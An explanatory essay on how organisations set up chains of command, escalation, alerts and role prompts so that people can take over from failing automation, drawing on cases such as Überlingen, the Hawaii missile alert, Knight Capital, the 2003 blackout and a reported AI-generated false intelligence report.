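# Chains of command, alerts and role prompts for people overseeing AI-enabled systems in emergencies

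## What people are asked to do when automation fails

Human oversight of automation means keeping a person available to watch an automated system, approve its actions or take control from it. Airliners and industrial plants have run this way for decades, and carmakers and software companies have adopted it more recently. When the automation fails, someone has to step in, often within minutes and sometimes within seconds. People spend some of that time working out who should step in, what that person may do without permission and what they should do first. Organisations try to shorten this delay with rules agreed beforehand, alerts, and messages that tell a person what their role is or what to do next.

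Suppose software controls the chlorine dose at a waterworks. A sensor drifts and begins to read low, so the software keeps adding more chlorine. A second sensor downstream triggers an alarm, which appears on a screen in the control room and on two phones. The shift operator sees it and assumes the process engineer is dealing with it, since the engineer changed the dosing settings last week. The engineer sees the same alarm at home and assumes the control room is dealing with it, since someone is on shift there. The supervisor sees that two experienced people have the alert and waits to hear from them. Twenty minutes later, nobody has switched the pump to manual, though any of the three could have done it in a minute.

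### Task, authority and accountability

An *operator* is a person who supervises or uses an automated system while it runs and may have to step in. Calling an operator "responsible" can mean several things, which at the waterworks are divided among different people. The shift operator has the *task* of watching the dosing. *Authority* is what a person or machine may do without asking anyone else, and the shift operator may well lack the authority to override a setting that the engineer chose. *Accountability* means having to answer afterwards for what one did or failed to do, and it might fall to the supervisor, who was not watching the gauges. An operator who sees a problem but lacks the authority to fix it has to phone around for someone who can, and that person is not watching the system.

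A *chain of command* is an order, agreed in advance, of who decides, who carries out the decision, and who takes over if someone is absent or does not respond. *Escalation* passes an alert to the next person in that order if the first does not respond within a set time. The waterworks had neither, and everyone got the message at once.

A system with a *human in the loop* waits for a person's decision, but one with a *human on the loop* has the authority to act by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) treat this as the crucial distinction for infrastructure such as power and water. They would put a person in the loop for restoring service after a failure and on the loop for steady running, and would leave people out altogether where a grid needs rebalancing within milliseconds. If nobody responds, a system with a human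 in the loop does nothing, while one with a human on the loop carries on, which is the danger at the waterworks.

Writers define "in the loop" and related terms differently. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out that some human overseers can influence the result only by stopping the machine, like a driver who can only take or refuse the one route that a navigation program offers. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) define a driver as in the loop when physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, on the loop when only monitoring, and out of the loop when not monitoring, even with both hands on the wheel. Unlike the infrastructure definition, which concerns permission, theirs concerns attention and physical control.

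### The levels of driving automation

For driving, the engineering standards body SAE International has its own scale in *J3016* (2021), which runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed while the driver steers, is Level 1. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over with or without warning, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains.

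The large change comes at Level 3, where the system does all the driving under certain conditions and the person need not supervise it. The person must still respond to a *takeover request*, the system's signal that they must resume control. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need anyone to take over within its permitted conditions, because it has a *safe fallback*, an action it takes by itself if nobody responds, such as slowing to a stop. Level 5 removes the limit on conditions. Vehicles without a driver may still use *remote assistance*, in which staff at a distance respond to a vehicle's queries or give it instructions, usually without steering it.

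These levels describe the role that the design gives a person, regardless of what the person is doing. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. So a Level 2 car stays at Level 2 when the driver picks up a phone, though the driver may feel that it has become a Level 3 car. One car can also offer features at several levels and switch between them during a trip, which can lead to *mode confusion*, a person's mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or which tasks are theirs.

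### From fault to action

To estimate how often plant staff will get an emergency action wrong, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divide the action into parts. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, by Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra, lists detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. Psychologists who study why bystanders fail to help add another step, accepting that the job is yours, which matters a good deal at the waterworks. That makes six stages between a fault and a useful response.

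Two kinds of message are relevant to the later stages. A *role prompt* is a message from the system, such as "you are driving", that tells a person which role they now hold. An *action prompt* is a message or on-screen checklist that gives the next steps for the emergency.

| Stage | At the waterworks | What should shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor or a person detects the fault | The downstream sensor reads high | Better monitoring; no message to staff can help yet |
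| Someone receives an alert and notices it | Three people read the alarm | The alert, with escalation behind it |
| That person recognises the job as theirs | Nobody does | The chain of command beforehand, a role prompt at the time |
| They understand the situation | Is the dose wrong, or the alarm? | An alert that names the fault; sometimes an action prompt |
| They choose what to do | Go to manual, or shut the line? | An action prompt, and authority that spares them a phone call |
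| They act | Switch the pump over | An action prompt, if the steps are unfamiliar |

The stages are less strictly ordered than they look in a table. People often want to know whether something is serious before they ask whose job it is, and they may go back a stage if they only half understand an alarm.

*Hesitation* is time lost after a person has noticed the alert. It excludes the time an alarm spends ringing in an empty room, which is an alerting fault and needs a different fix. Response time alone does not distinguish hesitation from useful work, because an operator could spend the same forty seconds comparing two gauges or wondering whether the engineer is handling the problem. A faster response is therefore weak evidence of a better one unless someone also checks what the person did.

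How much hesitation an emergency allows depends on the *time budget*, the time between a takeover request or alert and the moment when action would come too late. For a driver it may be a matter of seconds. The nuclear method handles this by separating two ways to fail. One probability, P<sub>t</sub>, is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. The other, P<sub>c</sub>, is the chance that the person goes wrong in one of the functions, for instance by misreading the situation. The chance of failing overall is

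P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>t</sub>)(1 − P<sub>c</sub>).

An operator with a 10% chance of running out of time and a 5% chance of making a mistake would fail 14.5% of the time. A prompt that gets the operator to act sooner lowers the chance of running out of time, but if it hurries them into the wrong action, it raises the chance of a mistake and can increase the overall failure rate.

Chang and colleagues list a complex or ambiguous authorisation chain, the problem at the waterworks, among the conditions that make coordination between teams less reliable. In their worked figures, a simple procedure with many steps has a base error rate of one in a thousand, and the lack of backup and peer checking raises that rate by a tenth. They therefore treat a second person as a safeguard, but at the waterworks the second and third people gave everyone a reason to wait. A related hazard is *social loafing*,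 putting less effort into a task because others share it. A colleague presumably helps most when both people know who acts and who checks.

### Why watching is poor preparation for stepping in

Every entry in the table's right-hand column assumes that the person, once reached, can do the job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that they often cannot in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants. She starts from the point that designers see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary set of duties, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

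Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, where an experienced one would adjust the process with a few well-timed actions. The out-of-practice operator then struggles to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Because operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, they need more skill than on an ordinary day, despite having had less practice.

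A person taking over from automation also needs to know what the process is currently doing, which past training can't teach. Bainbridge observes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must take over at once has no time to do so and has to make decisions with minimal information, even if a role prompt has told them they are in charge of the plant.

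People are also poor at monitoring. Citing vigilance studies from around 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if managers installed the computer because it makes decisions better and faster than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

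Some of Bainbridge's argument has held up better than the rest. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they had. Only two said they even sometimes practised with all the automatic flying aids off. The pilots still handled the aircraft reasonably well, although Bainbridge would have expected their manual control to suffer, most of all in its fine timing. Their thinking skills were weaker. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error.

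The researchers also switched off the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots and made each pilot's own altimeter give a wrong reading. All 16 said aloud that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In terms of the six stages, the pilots detected the fault and knew that dealing with it was their job, since each was flying the aircraft, but they had trouble understanding it. A louder alarm would have done little to help because they had already noticed the fault.

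Attention may explain part of this. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, against about 7% when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The study had 16 pilots and no earlier scores to compare, so it cannot show that years of automation caused the weakness. However, all the pilots said they had been thoroughly trained early on in the navigation they now found hard.

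The standard definition of *situation awareness*, from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, is perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), an automated adviser handled a navigation task and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively making decisions to passively receiving them. Operators who kept more control while the automation worked lost less awareness. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) describes two delays that follow from lost awareness, one in detecting the problem and another in regaining an understanding of what the system is doing. An alert shortens the delay in detecting the problem, but operators still need most of the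 time it takes to understand the system again.

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) argues that as automation becomes more reliable, its overseers know less about what is going on and are less likely to take over successfully. She calls this the automation conundrum. Overall results can still improve, because the system fails less often. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and people recover from 90 of those failures. An improved version fails 10 times, and people, now out of practice, recover from only 6. Unrecovered failures drop from 10 to 4, even though the recovery rate has fallen from 90% to 60%. However, a safety case written for the improved system may still assume the old rate.

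Results from cockpits should also be applied to cars with care. Merat and colleagues noted in 2018 that automation was commonly said to compromise drivers' ability to intervene, but that concrete evidence was still lacking. The effects they listed came mainly from aviation. The effect could plausibly be larger among drivers, most of whom have neither a pilot's years of training nor a co-pilot, but this is a guess, because driving is also a different task.

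Bainbridge's argument also applies to office work done with software agents, which are programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and that repeated requests for approval lead people to stop paying attention to what they approve. If so, putting a human in the loop does not protect against Bainbridge's problem, since people can approve actions as inattentively as they can watch a dial. The paper adds that newcomers may never develop the skills that oversight requires. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants where the first generation of automated systems relied on the skills of former manual operators.

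Bainbridge mostly recommended practice, either through a period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that is impractical, on a simulator. She noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, might require the most spending on training. She thought no operator could handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if reliable automatic protection was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She also drew on earlier work by Enstrom and Rouse to argue that a person has to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, which practice does not address. Otherwise, she wrote, the same problems arise as in human teams with no clear allocation of responsibility. At the waterworks, the pump would still have been running even if all three people had been expert at dosing chlorine by hand.

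## Deciding in advance who may act

The waterworks needed a page of rules that everyone had agreed on before the sensor drifted. Under such rules, the shift operator would decide on chlorine dosing, and if the operator didn't respond within three minutes, the process engineer would decide. Either could switch the pump to manual without asking. A person's order to stop would override the software, and if neither person responded, the software would drop to a fixed, safe dose. Such rules are quick to write. They fail mostly when they give someone a job that the person can't do, or when they don't cover the emergency that occurs.

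The page covers both who is in charge at a given moment and what nobody may change during an emergency. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) separates these in classifying 361 requirements for teams of people and robots. Control can pass back and forth during operation, but only within limits that designers set beforehand, such as a person's power to override the robot. Sharma and Pursiainen use the term *human in command* for people who set those limits, including the thresholds for escalation, and recommend this arrangement for crises and disaster recovery.

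### One decision-maker at a time

Emergency services have long used such rules. Firefighters in California developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s, after wildfires in which neighbouring agencies had worked with separate commanders and different radio terms. The US emergency agency FEMA sets out the current version in its *National Incident Management System* (2017). One incident commander has overall charge, and each person below takes orders from a single supervisor, which planners call *unity of command*. The first qualified responder to arrive takes command and keeps it until they brief a successor and hand over. Deputies must be able to do the whole job because they may have to take over without warning.

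Sometimes several organisations have legal authority over parts of the same emergency. If a ship catches fire in a harbour, for example, these may include the fire service, the coast guard and the port. The system then allows a *unified command*, in which their commanders agree on joint objectives but a single operations chief directs the crews, so the crews still receive one set of orders.

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), concluded from past disasters that the command system works best when responders already know each other and their tasks are routine. That is a worry when AI systems fail, because the people who have to cooperate may never have worked together, even if a chart sets out who is in charge. They might be a night nurse, a hospital IT technician and a software supplier's helpdesk in another country.

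### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

A named decision-maker also needs the means to carry out the decision. Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, express this as a pair of conditions:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should be responsible only for what they have permission to control, and should have permission to control only what they are able to control. *Responsibility* here covers both a person's duty beforehand and their accountability afterwards. *Ability* includes skill, time, tools, staff and a view of what is happening. The process engineer at home may know more about chlorine than anyone in the building, but she lacks the ability to act if her laptop can't connect to the pump.

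An operator who has responsibility without authority must call others for permission, while one whose authority exceeds their ability may act at once and do the wrong thing. An operator with full authority but only four seconds to use it has, in this scheme, almost no ability, so a promise that "the human can always override" means little. Flemisch and colleagues treat as the extreme case automation that does the whole task while a person keeps all the responsibility.

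They also separate the authority to control something from the authority to change who controls it. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated driving, the car could usually only suggest a change of control. It could make the change itself in a few cases, such as when it needed to brake in an emergency or when the driver did not respond to a takeover request. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop and stayed there until the driver took over. This rule works because the car has both the permission and the means to stop.

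HAVEit deliberately broke the conditions in one respect, by giving the driver authority that exceeded the driver's ability in some emergencies. The driver could override the car even when an emergency was too fast for human reactions, because the law required it.

The conditions are a design argument, and nobody can measure the three quantities on a common scale. A court may split blame 20 to 80 after an accident, but Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that the division is rarely a precise number beforehand. The inequality is more useful for checking whether each person on the list is allowed to take the action, and whether they could take it at three in the morning with the equipment in front of them.

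The scheme also describes two problems that can arise when the two members of a pair operate on different assumptions about who is in control. If a driver believes the car is in control but its software is set up for the driver to be, nobody steers. If both act as though they were in control, their actions can conflict, as happened with the two pilots of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Flemisch and colleagues consider missing control the more dangerous problem in a car. At Überlingen the problem was too much control, from two sources with no information about each other.

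### Two orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels were flying at the same height over southern Germany on crossing courses. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. The units on two converging aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

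The controller noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev crew to descend, and they began to do so. Seven seconds after his order, TCAS commanded the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew complied. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order, which the aviation journalist Learmount thinks may have reinforced the crew's decision. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

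The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) gives two immediate causes: air traffic control did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the TCAS command. It also found that the rules and manuals on what pilots should do when air traffic control and TCAS disagreed were incomplete and partly contradictory. Days after the crash, European officials had insisted that international rules already obliged pilots to follow the onboard system, but the German broadcaster DW reported evidence that both crews had done what they had learned was correct. BFU's finding is better evidence than the officials' assurance. The Tupolev crew lacked a rule for choosing between two conflicting orders, so a message telling them they were in command, which they already knew, would have made little difference.

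Albright describes a similar, earlier case from January 2001 in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*. Two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS, but the pilots saw each other in time.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that it is clear of the conflict. While the aircraft is departing from its clearance to follow the command, the controller is not responsible for separating it from the other aircraft affected. The rule therefore moves responsibility together with authority, as the inequality requires.

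Preferring the machine makes sense here because TCAS picks the two manoeuvres as a pair, so a pilot who disobeys also makes it dangerous for the other pilot to obey. The controller may also not know which TCAS instructions the crews have received. The Boeing crew told Zurich about their descent only 13 seconds before the collision. The waterworks has no such pairing, and a person there who doubts the sensor should be able to stop the software. A sensible rule for conflicts depends on who has the better information in the time available, and on what the others will do if someone departs from the plan.

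Zurich also had a second controller on the night shift, who could not help because he or she had gone to rest. BFU found that the company's management had tolerated this practice for years when traffic was light. The Boeing crew managed a much better handover that night. The copilot passed control to the captain before leaving for the lavatory, and the captain confirmed it a second later. The crew therefore already knew who was flying when the first TCAS warning sounded eleven seconds after that.

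### Authority to correct a mistake in Hawaii

Organisations often decide who may raise an alarm but forget to decide who may withdraw it. On 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a ballistic missile warning to phones across the state at 8:07 am. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

The US Federal Communications Commission reconstructed the delay in an April 2018 report. Staff realised the mistake almost at once, and the governor knew by about 8:09. A few minutes later the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but did not inform the public. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. Staff then had to work out which kind of official message they could use for a correction, and consulted FEMA, which runs the national alerting system. A supervisor then wrote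 the correction from scratch and sent it at 8:45. FEMA later said that the state had not needed its approval.

So the people in the room had the authority but weren't sure of it. That uncertainty explains only part of the 38 minutes. The commission found that the agency had never considered that it might send a false alert, so it had no procedure for dealing with one. Writing the correction took much of the last 15 minutes. If someone had told the supervisor at 8:10 that no permission was necessary, the correction might have gone out about twenty minutes sooner, but the supervisor would still have had to write it.

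The state's own investigation, led by the retired brigadier general Bruce Oliveira, also found that when staff were trying to cancel the alert, the officer who had sent it did not respond, and a colleague took over the mouse. No chart had appointed that colleague as a deputy. The agency later required a second officer to confirm an alert before it goes out, and wrote a correction message in advance. Having the message ready saves staff from writing one and makes clear that someone is allowed to send it.

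### Permission to cut off the power

A *pre-authorised action* is a step that a person may take in an emergency without asking, because the organisation has already given permission. A drastic example is *load shedding*, in which grid operators deliberately cut off some customers to save the rest of the system. If operators had to phone an executive first, the executive would probably ask how many hospitals would lose power, and the grid might fail before the operators got approval.

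The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory rules for the large grids of the United States and much of Canada. Its operating standard, TOP-001, requires each transmission operator to act, or instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable. Local power distributors and generating companies must follow these instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A separate emergency standard, EOP-011, requires plans for manual load shedding that staff can carry out in time.

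In these rules, a "transmission operator" is a company. Older versions, which NERC retired in 2017, required companies to give their control-room staff the responsibility and authority to act in real time. The current text puts a duty on the company, and staff depend on the company's own policy for explicit permission. If a control room relies on the national rule alone, its staff may lack explicit permission to act when they need to.

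Texas grid operators used this authority in February 2021, when a winter storm knocked out so many generators that the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. After nine minutes below that level, other generators would have started to disconnect. The operators repeatedly ordered more load to be cut, and the frequency recovered after a little over four minutes. Millions of people lost power, some for days, but the grid did not collapse.

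Before the blackout of August 2003, operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had the authority to shed load (cut power to some customers) but did not use it. Their alarm software had failed, and for much of the afternoon they did not understand how bad the situation was. They lacked a clear view of events, which Flemisch and colleagues count as part of ability. A joint US–Canadian task force found that shedding about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before a key line failed might have prevented the blackout, which reached some 50 million people. The task force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. Operators may well hesitate to use their authority if doing so could get them fired.

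### A worked example for a grid

Suppose a transmission company uses an AI system to run a group of large batteries and to advise on load shedding. The system may charge and discharge the batteries within set limits, but it has no means of disconnecting customers. The table gives one possible set of rules for three failures, with invented times and quantities.

| Failure | Decider | Deputy | Time before the deputy takes over | Actions permitted without asking | If nobody responds |
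|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system stops sending commands | Battery desk operator | Shift supervisor | 5 minutes | Run the batteries by hand on the day's agreed schedule | The batteries follow the schedule by themselves |
| A faulty meter leads the AI system to overload a line | Transmission desk operator | Operator at the next desk | 2 minutes | Block its commands, reverse the last one, change generators' output | The batteries stop discharging |
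| The AI system advises cutting off 200 megawatts, and its figures look odd | Shift supervisor | Senior transmission operator | 3 minutes | Check separate instruments, then refuse or cut up to 200 megawatts from an agreed list | No cut on the AI system's advice; ordinary relays still cut supply if the frequency falls too far |

The time limits for the decider and the deputy have to fit within the time the equipment can withstand the fault. If the line in the middle row can carry the overload for five minutes and the switching takes one, they have four minutes between them, so allowing two minutes each leaves no time to spare. The deputy therefore sits at the next desk, because someone asleep down the corridor would take most of two minutes to arrive. The supervisor can't be the deputy for every row, since the same fault might trigger two rows at once.

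Each row has a different default if nobody responds. If the AI system has stopped, the batteries can safely continue with the plan people agreed that morning. If it is overloading a line, continuing would be dangerous, so the batteries stop. If it recommends cutting off homes, that recommendation alone does not trigger any action. That decision is left to the relays in the last column because they measure frequency directly and do not depend on the AI system.

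The last row covers advice, which can fail without being exactly wrong. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analysed a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Its recommendations might keep changing, or the controller might not understand them in time. If this happens often enough, the controller may start ignoring the assistant altogether or accepting its advice without understanding it. The grid company could add a rule that if the advice changes twice within the three minutes, the supervisor drops it and works from the agreed list.

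To use a table like this, the operator has to recognise which row applies, but at the start a faulty meter can look much like a real overload. One remedy is to let the same person take the same first step in every row, such as blocking the AI system's commands, and sort out the cause afterwards. That helps only if blocking is harmless, which it might not be during a shortage, when the batteries could be holding up the frequency.

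### A false report in a chain that works

All of this makes it easier for people to act on the information they receive, which is dangerous if that information is false. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

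*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of an analyst who asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and thought it had almost started a war.

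The account comes from four anonymous people. Schuler notes that the Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US forces in the region, had not commented when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The broad outline is plausible and fairly detailed, but the claim about nearly starting a war is one person's opinion.

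If the account is right, the chain of command worked as intended. The report reached people with the authority to act, and they acted quickly. But they had less ability than authority, as Flemisch and colleagues use those terms, because they could order a boarding but could not see how anyone had identified the cargo. The familiar format made this worse by making the chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence. In Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, says that bad intelligence officers left out the uncertainty in their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

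Keating calls the episode a textbook case of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and overlook problems it has not flagged. He contrasts it with the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. Petrov was right, but a chain of command can hardly rely on people disobeying orders at the right moments. It is also unclear whether the officials who stopped the boarding were carrying out a required check or had become suspicious. According to sources cited in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, similar errors had happened before, and the military has no common standard for catching them.

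A chain of command can include such a check by naming someone who must trace an AI-generated claim back to its original evidence and who may hold the operation until that is done. Extra signatures would add little, because five officers who approve the same polished report have all relied on one chatbot. The check takes time, which the military probably had, since a cargo ship's voyage lasts days or weeks. The grid supervisor has three minutes, which is enough to look at a frequency meter that the AI system does not feed, but probably not enough to find out why the system proposed cutting off 200 megawatts.

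## Getting an alert to the person who must respond

The rules at the waterworks give the shift operator three minutes before the process engineer takes over. They work only if the alert reaches the operator, and if something starts a timer and calls the engineer when it runs out.

### The route of an alert

An alert begins with detection. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 North American blackout, describes two types of power grid alarm. A status alarm goes off when a device changes state, such as a circuit breaker opening. A limit alarm goes off when a measurement, such as the chlorine reading at the waterworks, passes a set value. Either way, an engineer has to decide beforehand what counts as abnormal.

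Many alarms don't require anyone to do anything. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that the operator must respond to. They co-chair the committee behind ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard. They would put conditions that the operator only needs to know about on a separate list, and they write that plants that review their alarms often remove half of them.

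Each alarm then needs a priority, which Dunn and Sands base on how soon the operator must act and what harm the operator can prevent. If an automatic cut-off would stop a tank from overfilling, ignoring the alarm should lead to an unwanted shutdown, so engineers should base the priority on the harm from a shutdown rather than an overflow. At some plants, engineers who applied this method changed 80% of the priorities, mostly to lower ones.

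Addressing an alert to a role, such as "shift operator", is safer than addressing it to a personal number, whose owner may be on holiday. A roster links the role to whoever is on duty, so an out-of-date roster can stop the alert from reaching that person.

The choice of channel depends on where the responder is likely to be. A sound reaches someone who is looking elsewhere but carries little information. A light or a message on a screen can show where the fault is, but only to someone facing it. Vibration works in noisy places if the person is carrying the device, and carmakers also build it into seats and steering wheels. Speech can name the fault and the remedy, but it takes several seconds and competes with conversation. HPOG, a human-performance group in the oil and gas industry, says an alarm should not startle the operator.

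The operator then acknowledges the alert, usually by pressing a button that stops the sound, but this is weak evidence that anyone has understood the problem. Dunn and Sands write that an operator who acknowledges an alarm with their back to the console is probably silencing one that keeps going off and clearing. It helps to check again whether the fault is still present. *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2026) studied rules that repeat an alert after ten minutes if the patient's reading is still abnormal.

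If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, it escalates. Suppose the chlorine alarm goes off on the shift operator's console at 2:10 am. Nobody has acknowledged it by 2:13, so the engineer's phone rings. She acknowledges at 2:14, and the console shows that she has taken the job, so the operator doesn't start a conflicting repair after returning from the pump hall. If the reading is still high at 2:19, the alert sounds again for both of them. If neither had answered, the software would have dropped to its fixed dose. A shorter timer would wake the engineer for alerts that the operator was about to answer, and a longer one would use up the time budget.

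### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

An email to a group or a shared mailbox skips most of this route. Nobody has to acknowledge it, no timer runs, and each recipient can assume someone else has read it. The sender can't tell whether anyone has opened the message or is dealing with the problem.

The stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after ignoring such emails. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still held old code for a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003.

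At 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that referred to the order-routing software and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

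The wording may have been part of the problem. Even someone who opened the email could have seen no harm in an abandoned function being disabled. An alert telling the engineer on call that orders were failing might have got more attention.

Senior staff did notice huge positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the firm's limits, so they had to know the limits by heart. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too. With an alert at 8:01, staff would still have had no procedure to follow, but a wrong repair before the market opened would probably have cost far less.

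The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made the emails part of its system monitoring. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay by a software engineer, urges caution about such reasoning. It says a regulator only has to show how people's work differed from how they should have worked, while someone who wants to learn from an accident has to accept that they can't know everything about it. If Knight's staff received dozens of similar emails on ordinary days, ignoring them would have seemed sensible until that morning.

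### A silent alarm system in Ohio

At the utility FirstEnergy, the software that raised alarms in the control room stalled shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003. The rest of the system kept collecting valid data, and for a long time nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had stopped. Automatic messages reached an IT engineer, but nobody told the staff running the grid.

The system paged the IT engineer at 14:20, when some remote terminals failed, and at 14:41, when the main server failed. It then moved the stalled alarm program to a backup server, which failed at 14:54 and triggered another page. IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed everything running. The alarm program was still frozen, but the staff did not check with the control room. An operator first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42. By then three major power lines had failed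 after touching trees, the first at 15:05.

Meanwhile, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was fine. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and the operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. Pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines after the servers failed, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed.

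MISO, the regional grid coordinator, received alarms about FirstEnergy's breakers, but its operators missed them. Each alarm identified a breaker but not its line, which operators had to look up separately because clicking on the alarm did not show it. Getting an alert to the right room is not enough if the recipient has to look up what it means.

FirstEnergy had no alarm that would sound if its alarm program failed. One solution is a *heartbeat*, a signal that the alarm program sends every few seconds to a separate monitor, which sounds a warning if the signal stops. NERC's *TOP-010-1*, a mandatory standard for grid companies, now requires a monitor that notifies the system operators when the alarm program fails, so the warning also goes to the right people. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that the monitor must not fail along with the alarm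 program.

A heartbeat that shows only that a program is running could have missed FirstEnergy's fault, because diagnostics at 15:08 found all the expected processes running. A stronger test regularly creates an artificial fault and checks that a clearly marked test alarm appears on the operator's screen.

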